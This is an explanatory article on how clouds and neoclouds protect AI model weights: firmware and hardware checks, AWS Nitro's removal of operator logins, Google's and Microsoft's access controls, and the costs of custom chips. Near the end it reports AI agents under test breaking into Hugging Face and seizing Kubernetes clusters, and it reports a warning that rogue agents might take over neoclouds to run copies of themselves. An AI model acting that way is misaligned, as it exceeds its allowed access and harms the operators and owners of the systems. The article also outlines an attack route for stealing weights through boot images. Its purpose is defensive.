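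An auditor could have caught the dummies by switching a few on and checking their GPUs' identities. NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each GPU at manufacture, so an auditor can send a GPU a random number to sign, then check the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and the list of GPUs in the shipment. A plastic and metal copy can't produce a signature. Random sampling also works much better for finding dummies than for finding implants, because if every server in a warehouse is a dummy, testing one is enough.

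A computer in the warehouse could defeat the test by passing the question to the real GPU in another country and sending back its genuine answer. To prevent this, the auditor would have to disconnect the server from every network before the test and connect directly to it. Starting a big GPU server in an ordinary warehouse is also awkward, because it needs a lot of power and cooling.

Jacobs writes in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that some American lawmakers want advanced chips to report their location. Jacobs also reports NVIDIA's argument that diverted servers get no official support or software updates. This could leave companies that buy scarce GPUs through unofficial resellers with firmware flaws they can't fix.

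### Who builds the neoclouds' servers

The link to Supermicro is less clear for neoclouds other than Lambda and Crusoe. CoreWeave uses Dell for at least some racks, and Nebius designs many of its own servers. Hyperscalers have also bought from Supermicro, which thanked Apple and AWS as customers in its 2018 letter. AWS now designs its own main boards, but a company that does this can still end up with another manufacturer's servers by buying a business that uses them. Bloomberg said the suspicious boards came to Amazon's attention this way.

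Neither the Bloomberg reports nor the criminal cases give a neocloud much reason to think that Dell's hardware is safer than Supermicro's. The repeated failures of Supermicro's BMC signature check are a better reason to compare the two, because they concern the product and outsiders have reproduced them. The criminal cases matter indirectly, because a neocloud needs its manufacturer to supply firmware fixes for years, and legal trouble could distract or weaken the company. Supermicro's shares lost a third of their value the day after the indictment.

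### What a buyer can check on delivery

Meyer notes that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, American intelligence preferred to add spying hardware to equipment on its way to the buyer. Tampering in transit is a better-documented threat than a chip added at the factory, so a buyer should check the servers that arrive as well as the factory that made them.

The buyer can first open the servers and inspect the boards. It usually doesn't have the manufacturer's design files, so it has to compare the boards with each other or with photographs of a reference board. A single odd board would stand out, but the same extra component on every board might look like part of the design. X-rays help find chips hidden under other parts or between layers, though few buyers could X-ray thousands of servers.

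Firmware is easier to check thoroughly, as long as the buyer doesn't rely on the BMC's own readout. A technician can attach a reader to the flash chip, compute a fingerprint of the contents and compare it with the manufacturer's. Some parts of the flash hold settings that differ between machines, so the manufacturer has to specify which parts should match. A sensible compromise would be to check a sample of machines this way and rewrite the BMC and boot firmware on every machine before its first use. Attestation can cover the GPUs and network cards that support it.

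The buyer should also record the public key of every TPM, GPU and network card that has one. If somebody later swaps a motherboard or GPU, the key will change even if the sticker stays the same. Staff should then run each new server on an isolated network for some time and log every connection it attempts. The implants that Bloomberg described had to contact someone outside, and a BMC on a closed management network would have no route out.

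The table shows what each check could find. Its entries are inferred from how the parts work, because no public trial has tested these checks against planted implants.

| Check | Fake or swapped server | Altered firmware | Added chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial labels and paperwork | Unreliable | No | No |
| Signed reports from GPUs, TPM and network cards | Yes | Yes, for the firmware they cover | Usually not |
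| Reading the flash chip directly | No | Yes, with the manufacturer's fingerprints | No, if the chip changes data only as the processor reads it |
| Comparing boards by eye or X-ray | Yes, for a dummy | No | Sometimes |
| Logging traffic on an isolated network | No | Only if it tries to connect | Only if it tries to connect |

An extra chip is the hardest thing for a buyer to find, but a buyer can limit the damage from one by keeping the BMC network closed. Confidential computing would also help against a chip that attacks through the BMC. None of the four neoclouds has published a full account of its delivery checks.

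### How a hyperscaler's own boards compare

A company that designs its own board has the drawings, so it can check a finished board against them, as Supermicro does in its factories. It also chooses which chips to register and when. A neocloud that records keys on delivery has to assume that nobody swapped a chip earlier, while Google records each Titan chip's key in a registry before the board factory and the courier handle the machine. A replacement chip's key wouldn't be in the registry, so moving a sticker wouldn't hide the swap.

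This doesn't cover the whole board, because the registry identifies only the Titan chip and wouldn't reveal an extra device beside it.

A neocloud could get part of the same protection by contract. It could ask the manufacturer to record each server's TPM and GPU keys in the factory and send the signed list separately from the shipment. Comparing the list with the machines that arrive should expose a swap in a warehouse or a lorry. The list would offer less protection against a dishonest insider at the manufacturer, who might be able to change it.

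## Administrator access: documents and incidents

Once a server is in use, the cloud's own administrators are best placed to read its memory. On an ordinary virtualized host they can log in with full control, and QEMU has a debugging command that saves a virtual machine's entire memory to a file. An engineer who ran it while a model was loading could get the weights without exploiting any flaw. With confidential computing, the engineer would get encrypted data instead, but most deployed models probably run without it.

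A cloud can restrict who uses these logins, or it can remove them. AWS says it has removed them from every Nitro server.

### How a server runs without logins

Administrators log in to restart programs, install updates, read error messages and investigate faults. A cloud that wants to remove the login has to provide another way to do each of these jobs:

1. It leaves remote-login programs, shells and consoles out of the host's software.
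2. It writes a fixed set of commands for routine work, such as restarting a machine or reporting its health.
3. It checks who sent each command and whether they may use it, and logs the request.
4. It lets the host run only software it has signed, so nobody can put a login program back.
5. It finds another way to investigate faults that the commands can't fix.

AWS says that even its most privileged operators can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Liguori writes that Nitro has no equivalent of root, the Linux administrator account with unrestricted access.

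Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of their review for NCC Group, report that Nitro's design prevents AWS staff from running arbitrary commands, patching a single server with its own version of the software, or moving a customer's data to another machine. There is also no emergency procedure that bypasses these protections. Many companies keep one for outages, but an attacker who gains access to it can use it too.

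The fifth step has the biggest drawback. When a subtle fault appears on a production server, AWS's engineers can't investigate it there. They have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware, and they can do this only if the customer asks. AWS accepts that this is less convenient.

AWS makes the same claim for GPU servers. According to AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts*, AWS said that no Amazon employee can reach data that customers send to a GPU on its P4, P5, G5 and G6 servers. It also aimed to encrypt every externally accessible link between devices, but was then still planning to do this with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. On the older servers, a technician with no login might still have been able to record data from a link.

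### Keeping out the people who run the software

Nitro keeps AWS staff off the host, but it doesn't stop a customer's engineers from logging in to the customer's virtual machines. The same problem arises inside AWS, because the team that runs Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, would normally be able to log in to the machines that hold the models.

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains how the company dealt with this in Mantle, the program that runs models for Bedrock. AWS didn't install SSH (the usual remote-login program), its own Session Manager or serial consoles there, and it installs only signed updates. The parts that handle model weights also have to prove through a virtual TPM that they started with the expected software. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all of Bedrock's models now run on Mantle.

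Customers can similarly lock out their own staff by using machine images that support attestation, as AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes. An AI company worried about its own engineers may gain more from this than from anything AWS does to the host.

### Who can change the code

The software AWS runs today has no login, but the next version could add one, or a command that copies memory. The claim that administrators have no access therefore depends on who can change the software.

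AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how AWS reviews and releases changes to Nitro. At least one other member of the team and a long-serving engineer from EC2, AWS's server rental service, must review each change. AWS's independent security team also reviews significant changes. An automated pipeline then builds and tests the software, signs it with a private key that only the pipeline can use, and logs every signature. A separate system installs the new version in stages across AWS's regions and reverses the change if servers start to malfunction.

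An insider at AWS who wanted to add a command that copies one customer's memory would need two reviewers to miss it or agree to it. Since the design doesn't allow special versions for single servers, the altered software would go to the whole fleet, where other engineers might find it. But the insider could write code that does nothing until it runs on that customer's machine, and monitoring for malfunctions during the rollout probably wouldn't detect it. A deliberate bug would be even harder to catch, because reviewers might take it for an honest mistake.

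The insider could try to change the permissions instead of the code. Redford and Kuan write that the rules on which staff may use which commands go through the same review as the software, so administrators can't quietly grant themselves more access.

AWS says much less about the people who maintain the pipeline. Somebody must be able to repair it, and anyone who could make it sign a file of their choice wouldn't need to deceive any reviewers, since the Nitro Controller would accept the file as genuine. The outside review doesn't settle whether a maintainer could do this, because AWS had redacted parts of the document on how it distributes Nitro updates.

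These controls protect well against one employee and fairly well against two or three working together, but they can't protect customers from AWS as a company. If its management decided to add such a command, or a court forced the company to, the engineers could write, approve and install it through the normal process. NCC Group reached a similar conclusion about Google's service for phone users.

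### What AWS promises in its contract

AWS (2023) announced in May 2023 that it had added a promise to its service terms that its personnel have no technical means to read or copy customers' content on Nitro servers, or on encrypted EBS volumes attached to them. AWS also promises that its administrative commands always require authentication and authorization, and that it always logs their use. The wording is the same in the AWS terms of 11 May 2026.

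A promise in a contract is better evidence than a white paper, since a customer might be able to sue if it turned out to be false. But the clause doesn't cover unencrypted EBS volumes, which customers can still choose, or files in Amazon's S3 storage, where many customers keep their model weights. It covers AWS's personnel, not outside intruders. AWS promises to keep logs but doesn't promise to show them to customers, and the clause sets no compensation.

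The terms also exclude Outposts, which are servers AWS installs in customers' own buildings, from every commitment that depends on AWS's own guards and locks.

### Approved access at Google

Google Cloud staff have no access to customers' data by default, but they can get it. Google Cloud says in a February 2025 document that an employee who needs access must be on an access list, use a trusted device, log in with a hardware security key and give a reason, such as a support ticket. The tools may then require a colleague's approval. Customers enrolled in Access Approval must also agree.

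Google gives four kinds of reasons for such access: a customer's request for help, an outage, a legal demand, and a review that Google starts itself. In its example of a review, a virtual machine seems to be mining bitcoin, and Google confirms that malware is using up the machine's capacity, then removes the malware. Google doesn't explain how, but doing so implies some route into the machine or its disk. AWS says no such route exists on Nitro.

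Engineers can also reach data without the customer's approval during an outage. They still can't bypass the access list for that data, and customers of supported services get a log entry.

Google's documents leave it unclear whether staff always need a second person's approval to access customer data. The February 2025 document says that staff can't access the data unless somebody else approves the request, but its list of conditions requires approval only if the tools require it. A Google Cloud overview calls access by one person acting alone "extremely difficult". Google is stricter about its most basic internal services, where even emergency access requires another employee's approval, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*.

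Google's customer logs, called Access Transparency, are an advantage over AWS's contract, but they have gaps. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* explains that the logs leave out access by Google's standard automated systems and by code that has passed its reviews. A customer can therefore see when a support engineer opened a file, but not when a reviewed program read it. Google checks that code with Binary Authorization for Borg, which is meant to ensure that staff have reviewed production software before it runs. A malicious insider would face much the same obstacle as at AWS.

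In daily operation, Google and AWS may be more alike than their public claims suggest. Google uses programs called safe proxies to review and run risky commands, so engineers don't need to connect to servers over SSH. It aims for automation to make every production change, with audited emergency access as the exception. Apart from that emergency access, this is quite similar to AWS's fixed commands.

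Google's document covers its whole cloud, including storage and databases, while AWS's strongest claim covers Nitro servers and encrypted disks, so the two are not directly comparable. For its services in general, AWS describes a model much like Google's, in which operators get the minimum access they need, only while they need it, and AWS logs and audits any access to systems with customer data. A customer who keeps weights in storage at either company depends on access approvals and encryption to protect them.

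Both companies let customers hold encryption keys outside the cloud. Google can also tell the customer the reason for each request to use such a key. External keys protect a stored weight file, but the weights in a running server's memory are already decrypted.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

A system of approvals works only if the person approving understands the request. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. According to ProPublica, only US citizens with security clearances may access the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft had cleared US citizens, called "digital escorts", supervise the engineers.

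The escorts were meant to prevent spying and sabotage, but some were former military personnel with little coding experience. ProPublica found that they often lacked the technical skill to police engineers who knew far more than they did. An escort without that skill may not recognize a harmful command even while watching it.

The arrangement lasted for nearly a decade. Microsoft repeatedly said it had told the government about the arrangement, but a security plan it gave the Defense Department, obtained by ProPublica, didn't mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions, according to ProPublica. The company stopped using engineers in China for the department.

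Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered a review. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned cloud vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep digital records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). These records help later investigations if someone who understands the commands reads them.

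Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for US public bodies. It wouldn't say whether engineers in other countries would take over the Defense Department work or whether it would keep using escorts.

The reporting exposed a weak control, but it doesn't establish that anyone stole data because of it. The case is still the most useful one here because the engineers had permission to work on the systems. Microsoft's Cerberus chips check whether firmware is genuine, but an authorized engineer has no need to alter firmware. A design like Nitro's would have helped more, because experienced engineers review a command's code before anyone can use it, so nobody has to judge the command while a more skilled colleague waits.

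The department had a detailed security plan from a major supplier, but it left out the people doing some of the work. Customers of any cloud should therefore ask who maintains the servers, where those people are and which company employs them. Google publishes a list of the outside companies that help run its services.

### Why bare metal doesn't remove the operator

Bare metal removes the hypervisor, which is the simplest way for staff to read a customer's memory. But the operator's staff still start the machine, connect it to the network and repair it, and each of these jobs gives them a way to access it.

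Whoever builds the boot image can add a login key or a hidden program to it. CoreWeave's servers load their operating system over the network at every start, so a change to the image would take effect at the next restart. On Lambda's Bare Metal Instances the DPU supplies the boot disk, so anyone who controls the card's software could alter the data as the server reads it. The DPU also carries the server's ordinary network traffic, including any weights that the customer hasn't encrypted. Anyone with an administrator account on the BMC can also get into the server.

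Managed Kubernetes adds another route, because an administrator of the cluster's control software can normally start a container with full rights on any server in the cluster. CoreWeave says its support team must change a cluster's configuration before the customer can use Hubble, a tool for watching network traffic, so its staff can change at least some settings inside customers' clusters.

An attacker who took over an operator's engineering account could combine these routes:

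1. The attacker adds a small program to the boot image for one server.
2. They restart the server through the BMC. The customer sees a crash, which is common in large GPU clusters.
3. The server loads the altered image and rejoins the cluster.
4. The customer's software loads the model again, and the attacker's program copies the weights from the host's memory.

Secure boot would block the altered image if the attacker couldn't sign it, but on many servers someone with full control of the BMC can turn secure boot off. Measured boot is a better defence because the customer can encrypt the weights and have an outside service release the key only if the TPM's record matches the expected image. An altered image, or a server with secure boot turned off, would start but never receive the key. The customer has to set this up and keep the list of expected measurements current, and it only works if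 the operator gives access to the TPM.

AWS's bare-metal servers depend on AWS in the same way, because Nitro Cards supply their disk and network. The difference is that AWS says its staff have no login to those cards, and its contract makes no exception for bare metal.

In October 2026, criminals breached Fireworks AI through a cloud provider, and they may have used access meant for the provider's operators. Whatever route they took, giving a provider's staff fewer ways into customers' machines leaves fewer for an intruder to use.

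### What to ask a neocloud

CoreWeave's security overview mainly explains how customers control their own users, manage encryption keys for their stored files and get audit logs for storage. It doesn't cover which CoreWeave employees can log in to servers, DPUs or BMCs, who approves their access, or whether customers can see a record of it. CoreWeave may well have strict rules and share them privately with large customers.

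Lambda can give up its login to a Private Cloud cluster, which should remove the most direct route of access, but a customer also needs to know who then controls the DPUs and BMCs.

Nebius and Crusoe mostly rent out virtual machines, so their customers should first find out whether staff can log in to the host, whether anyone can save a virtual machine's memory for debugging, and what happens to the saved copy.

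The answers matter because practice varies a lot. SemiAnalysis reported practices ranging from a single login for every server at one provider to the read-only access that leading AI labs generally allow. Read-only access prevents tampering, but a thief only needs to read the weights, so a lab has to check that this access excludes model files, encryption keys and memory.

### What a neocloud could copy

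Much of AWS's design is software and procedure, which a neocloud could reproduce with a DPU and signed images. The table's assessments are inferences from how the parts work, because no neocloud has published a tested equivalent.

| AWS's measure | What a neocloud could do | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| No login on the host | Build its host and DPU images without SSH, a shell or a console | The DPU's own BMC and the server's BMC still have logins |
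| Fixed, logged commands | Run a small program on the DPU that accepts only a short list of commands | The operator has to write and maintain it |
| Signed software only | Turn on secure boot with its own keys, and keep the signing key in an automated build system | Manufacturers sign the BMC and boot firmware |
| BMC behind the Nitro Controller | Put BMCs behind a gateway that allows only restarts and sensor readings | Nothing like the Controller checks the BMC's firmware before it starts |
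| No special version for one server | Install the same image everywhere and compare measurements | Servers from several manufacturers need different firmware |
| Promise in the contract | Write the same clause | The promise is only as good as the measures above it |

The BMC is the hardest part of a hyperscaler's design for a neocloud to copy. A neocloud can remove every login from its own software and still have a manufacturer's BMC with an administrator account in each server. A gateway reduces the number of people who can use that account, but the gateway also needs an administrator.

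A small company may also find the staffing harder than the technology. AWS's process needs an author and two reviewers for each change, plus other people to run the build system. At a neocloud with a handful of infrastructure engineers, the same person may write the image, sign it, install it and respond when it fails. An outside company could hold one of the keys needed to approve a release, although that would slow down urgent repairs.

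Debugging without logins would probably hurt a neocloud more than it hurts AWS. GPU servers fail often, and a neocloud may need engineers from NVIDIA or the server's manufacturer to look at a faulty machine. A workable compromise is to allow logins only after the customer's job has ended and the server's memory and disks are empty. Staff could then investigate most hardware faults without access to anyone's weights. For faults that appear only while a customer's job is running, the neocloud could ask the customer's permission to log in and give them a recording of the session.

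## The case for custom silicon and the case for buying

A neocloud could copy most of how AWS keeps administrators out, except for the controller that checks the BMC. Companies disagree about whether parts like that are worth designing, and most of those arguing for either approach also sell products based on it. AWS makes the fullest case for custom hardware, and Google and Microsoft make similar arguments. NVIDIA, Supermicro and CoreWeave argue for buying.

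### One company in charge of the machine

AWS's best argument for custom silicon is that it controls the whole startup of a Nitro server, including how the parts interact, while no single company is responsible for all the code on an OEM server.

Single ownership should also speed up patching. The patch for October's network-boot flaw had to pass through several companies before operators could install it, while AWS can write, sign and install a Nitro Card patch on its own.

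A hyperscaler can also leave out features it doesn't need, such as the web consoles and old login protocols where Moore found many of the flaws he reported. It can register its chips' keys earlier than a buyer can.

Providers also differ in experience. AWS has run servers without dom0 since 2017. Mark Boost, chief executive of Civo, a cloud company that competes with neoclouds, says in Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers* that some neoclouds "have little experience in running cloud services". He groups CoreWeave with the hyperscalers as more mature, so his complaint is more about young companies than about the servers they buy.

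The tests of neoclouds support a more mundane argument for custom hardware, which is that it leaves fewer settings for someone to forget. In October 2024, Patel and Nishball found wrongly set InfiniBand partition keys at some neoclouds. They said the keys were quick to learn and urged customers to check them personally. Nanos and colleagues found the same mistake in 2026. If engineers keep getting a well-known and fairly easy job wrong, it helps to have one team do it once for every server.

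### What tenants can't check

The main weakness of the case for custom silicon is that outsiders have checked little of it, so tenants have to take it on trust. AWS may well patch faster than a neocloud, for example, but outsiders can't measure this because AWS rarely has to announce its flaws. Single ownership also concentrates the risk, because a bad release could reach the whole fleet through one signing system.

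The argument for having one owner also covers less of a GPU server than of an ordinary one, because NVIDIA supplies so much of a GPU server. For AI work, the single owner mostly controls the boot process, the management system and the ordinary network.

Even the best result for Nitro from outside researchers is partly due to its software. The hypervisor that stopped the attack by Hertogh and colleagues ran on an ordinary Intel CPU, and a neocloud with good kernel engineers could build a similar defence.

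### Buying the same protections

SemiAnalysis writes that CoreWeave faces the same isolation problem that AWS addresses with Nitro and Azure with Boost, because CoreWeave's tenants control whole machines. CoreWeave addresses it with a card that anyone can buy, the BlueField DPU. The company says in *Building for What's Next* that putting one in every node keeps each customer's workloads "fully isolated and protected".

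Most of the custom protections now have a commercial counterpart. A DPU in zero-trust mode does much of what a Nitro Card does, and Caliptra brings some of Titan's checks to chips that other companies sell. The S.A.F.E. programme publishes reviews of firmware that buyers couldn't otherwise inspect. Confidential computing arguably gives tenants more assurance than Nitro does, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign the attestation evidence rather than the cloud company.

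Buyers also get improvements without their own chip design team. Converge Digest's *Crusoe Confirms NVIDIA BlueField-4 Deployment* reports Crusoe's move from one BlueField generation to the next, partly to tighten control over virtualized tenants.

NVIDIA now sells racks with the isolation hardware already wired in, under its Astra design. It also supplies DPU programs that separate tenants' networks, deliver storage and monitor the server from outside the tenant's reach. NVIDIA argues that keeping network policies on the DPU gives operators clearer audit trails and prevents "configuration drift", in which servers that should be identical slowly become different. If that works, it would address the complaint about forgotten settings better than any single locked card does.

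### Integration, and dependence on NVIDIA

Having the right parts doesn't make a server secure, and the default configuration may not include them. Supermicro's *Air & Liquid-Cooled B300 Systems* (2025) describes an eight-GPU server with two BlueField-3 DPUs. But Supermicro's online store lists its preconfigured eight-GPU B300 server with two ordinary ConnectX-7 cards for the general network and no BlueField. Colfax, a reseller, describes the TPM for its version as an optional kit. A neocloud that planned to lock its DPUs and seal its credentials with TPMs could order a standard machine and get neither a DPU nor a TPM.

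A cloud that buys its security hardware still has to lock each card, collect and check the attestation reports, and keep the list of expected firmware current. NVIDIA sells help with some of this. According to Supermicro, NVIDIA's NCX Infra Controller finds and sets up GPU servers, manages them from one customer to the next and works with DPU-based security. This reduces the engineering work but makes the cloud depend on NVIDIA for another layer of its system.

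NVIDIA already has a strong hold on neoclouds. Asianet Newsable reports that NVIDIA invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026 and announced another $2 billion for Nebius in March. NVIDIA also has an option to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN, a bitcoin miner that now also rents out GPUs. Under a $6.3 billion agreement, NVIDIA can buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, which makes it CoreWeave's supplier, investor and potential customer. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that many people believed NVIDIA gave preference to buyers of its networking equipment when GPUs were short. If that is true, neoclouds aren't entirely free to choose their security hardware.

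Relying on NVIDIA for several components is a security risk as well as a commercial one. On an AWS GPU server, the card that limits the network comes from a different company than the GPU. On a neocloud's Astra rack, NVIDIA signs the firmware for the GPUs, the DPU and the fast network cards. An attacker who stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or found a flaw in code that these products share, might defeat several layers of security at once. NVIDIA may well keep separate keys for each product, which would reduce the risk.

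### What the hardware costs

Patel and Nishball advised new neoclouds in 2024 to skip the BlueField-3. They explained that NVIDIA had pitched DPUs mainly to ordinary clouds, which save money when a card takes networking off the CPU and frees cores to rent out. GPU customers barely use the CPU, so the freed cores are worth little. Patel and Nishball also thought bare metal didn't need network virtualization. They estimated that dropping two BlueFields, choosing a cheaper CPU and halving the memory would together save $13,600 on a $270,000 server, about 5 percent.

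A hyperscaler can recover some of the cost of its card by renting out more cores on ordinary servers, while a GPU neocloud has to justify the cost almost entirely on security grounds. This difference explains a lot about who builds these cards.

The sum looks small in 2026. The example below covers four years and makes these assumptions:

- **Server.** An eight-GPU B300 server costs $550,000 without DPU. AVADirect's *Supermicro GPU SuperServer AS -8126GS-NB3RT-01-G2* gave $551,319 in May 2026 for the model that Supermicro's store lists without BlueFields, and Colfax asked $515,809 for a similar machine in June. According to Capital Brief's *IREN buys 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, to raise $8.5b in equity*, IREN agreed to pay Dell $3.5 billion for more than 50,000 B300s. That is about $560,000 for every eight, though the total may include other equipment.
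- **Cards.** Each server gets two BlueField-3s at $4,000 each. The reseller's page *GPU-NVDPU-BA3220 NVIDIA B3220 DPU / SmartNIC* charged €3,446 a card for ten or more, or about $4,000 at $1.15 to the euro. Supermicro's store listed a storage version of the BlueField-3 at an original price of $2,578.
- **Staff.** Ten engineers write the DPU software, update firmware and check servers between customers. Each costs $400,000 a year, which comes to $16 million over four years.
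- **Own chips.** A hyperscaler spends $1 billion to design, test and maintain its own cards over the same four years, and $4,000 per server to make them. It puts them in 2 million servers, most of which have no GPUs.

The staff and chip-design figures are guesses, because cloud companies don't usually publish them.

| Fleet | Bought cards, per server | Staff, per server | Cards as share of total | Staff as share of total | Own design instead, per server |
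|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 servers (1,024 GPUs) | $8,000 | $125,000 | 1.2% | 18.3% | $7.8 million |
| 6,250 servers (50,000 GPUs) | $8,000 | $2,560 | 1.4% | 0.5% | $164,000 |
| 18,750 servers (150,000 GPUs) | $8,000 | $850 | 1.4% | 0.2% | $57,300 |
| 2 million servers, mostly without GPUs | $8,000 | Not estimated | Not comparable | Not estimated | $4,500 |

The total here is the server, the cards and the staff. Power and buildings would make the shares smaller still.

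BlueField cards are a trivial expense for any neocloud with tens of thousands of GPUs. IREN expects a fleet of 150,000 GPUs to support more than $3.7 billion in yearly revenue, or about $197,000 for every eight GPUs. At that rate, a server's revenue covers the price of its two BlueFields in about two weeks. The cards also make up a smaller share of the price of more expensive servers. In August, Servermall's *NVIDIA B300 GPU Servers* listed machines at roughly €710,000 to €729,000 before tax, which would put the cards at just under 1 percent of the server price.

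Staff are the main cost for a small cloud. A company with 128 servers can't sensibly hire ten people for this, so it will probably hire one or two and leave some of the work undone, or pay for software. Software can also be expensive. In 2024, Patel and Nishball gave a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year for an NVIDIA management package, or $36,000 a year for an eight-GPU server, and advised neoclouds not to buy it.

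The custom design breaks even at 250,000 servers, where the $4,000 saved on each one covers the $1 billion design cost. If all of them are eight-GPU servers, that is 2 million GPUs. The result depends heavily on the guess about design cost. At $100 million, breaking even would take 25,000 servers, or 200,000 GPUs, which is within reach of the largest neoclouds.

CoreWeave could probably afford to design its own chip anyway. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2.58 billion, according to Asianet Newsable, so spending $250 million a year on chip design would take 2 to 3 percent of revenue at that rate. But the project would save no money at that cost, so CoreWeave would be paying for control, and it would have to wait for the chip.

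### What laboratories and RAND ask for

Neither the AI laboratories nor RAND seems to require a cloud to design its own chips. Published lists of the server hardware that laboratories demand from their clouds are hard to find. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading laboratories make demands about access, such as limiting the operator's staff to read-only access. A neocloud can meet these demands with commodity servers if it closes off the BMCs and the DPUs.

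RAND's SL4 requires confidential computing and bans general-purpose machines at critical points, but neither requirement depends on who designed the chip. A commodity server with TDX and a GPU in confidential mode could meet the first, while a GPU server with Nitro Cards might not, unless one accepts AWS's argument that Nitro is itself a form of confidential computing. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues identifies gaps in the GPUs themselves, which affect every cloud that uses them.

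AI labs also rent heavily from neoclouds. OpenAI and Anthropic are both customers, according to Nanos and colleagues. They may be satisfied with the hardware, or just unable to get enough GPUs elsewhere. They may also keep their most valuable weights off these machines, but outsiders can't check this.

### Sutskever's warning

In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote on X that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity", Asianet Newsable reported. The next time AI agents go rogue, he wrote, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and asked companies whose AI models are good at security to help them.

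He wrote this after an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents uploaded a malicious description file to the service that processes datasets, which exposed the credentials of the machine that read it. A second upload let them run their own code. Thirteen hours later they had full control of several Kubernetes clusters, which had no rule to stop containers from requesting administrator rights. OpenAI said that the agents were fixated on finding the solution to a security test, so Sutskever's scenario, in which agents seek computers to run on, goes further than this incident.

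The agents didn't need to touch the firmware or the BMC, and a better boot chip wouldn't have stopped them. Agents that wanted GPUs would probably target the software that assigns servers to customers, or a login like the one that gave a single provider full control of every machine. AWS's quotas and short-lived credentials would help more than its chips against such attacks. At a neocloud, a firewall on a locked DPU could keep a compromised server from contacting outside systems.

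The replies weren't about hardware either. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote "Send them my way", which was both an offer of help and a sales pitch. Asianet Newsable noted that CoreWeave already points to its access management, container security, encryption and network controls, and that Nebius had brought in the security company CrowdStrike. These are sensible measures against the kind of attack that hit Hugging Face.

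Sutskever gave no evidence about particular companies, but at least one large buyer broadly agrees with him. Patrick Wendell, the Databricks co-founder who found only one neocloud worth considering for customers' workloads, wrote that some "top" neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms", according to Asianet Newsable. That same month, Nebius had told its shareholders that Databricks chose its cloud after "a rigorous evaluation". The two statements are compatible because Nebius was referring to Databricks' own AI research, for which Databricks seems to have less strict standards than for its customers' data.

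### Hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds

Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, which makes the choice between custom and commodity hardware less clear for customers. Nanos and colleagues list Microsoft, Google and Amazon among the companies that rent from them. Asianet Newsable reports that SpaceX rents computing power to Google, which designs its own AI chips, and to Anthropic, which expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it contracted for.

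Microsoft's deals are the best documented. Nebius is building capacity for Microsoft in New Jersey and expects to deliver more than half by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027. A switch from temporary to permanent power delayed part of that capacity. IREN has brought the first of its Horizon data centres online for Microsoft.

Public accounts of these deals cover power, dates and money, but they don't establish which security hardware the sites use or whether Microsoft or the neocloud controls it. Microsoft could have its own Azure Boost cards and Cerberus chips fitted in the servers, which would make them much like its own. It could take bare-metal machines and run its own software, while the neocloud kept the BMCs and perhaps the DPUs. Or it could rent a finished service and rely on the neocloud for all of it. Big customers can get designs changed. Asianet Newsable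 reports that IREN delayed opening another site partly because an unnamed customer had asked for a design change, though nothing suggests that the change concerned security.

Nebius is responsible for power and delivery at the New Jersey site, so its staff or contractors presumably work in the building. They would then have the kind of physical access that confidential computing protects against poorly. If the servers include Azure Boost and Cerberus, those would still help against a tenant or a remote intruder.

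It also isn't clear whether Microsoft uses this capacity for its own models or rents some of it to Azure customers. A customer who chooses Azure for its security chips should therefore ask whose data center the machine is in, who can log in to its BMC and whether the Host Attestation Service covers it.
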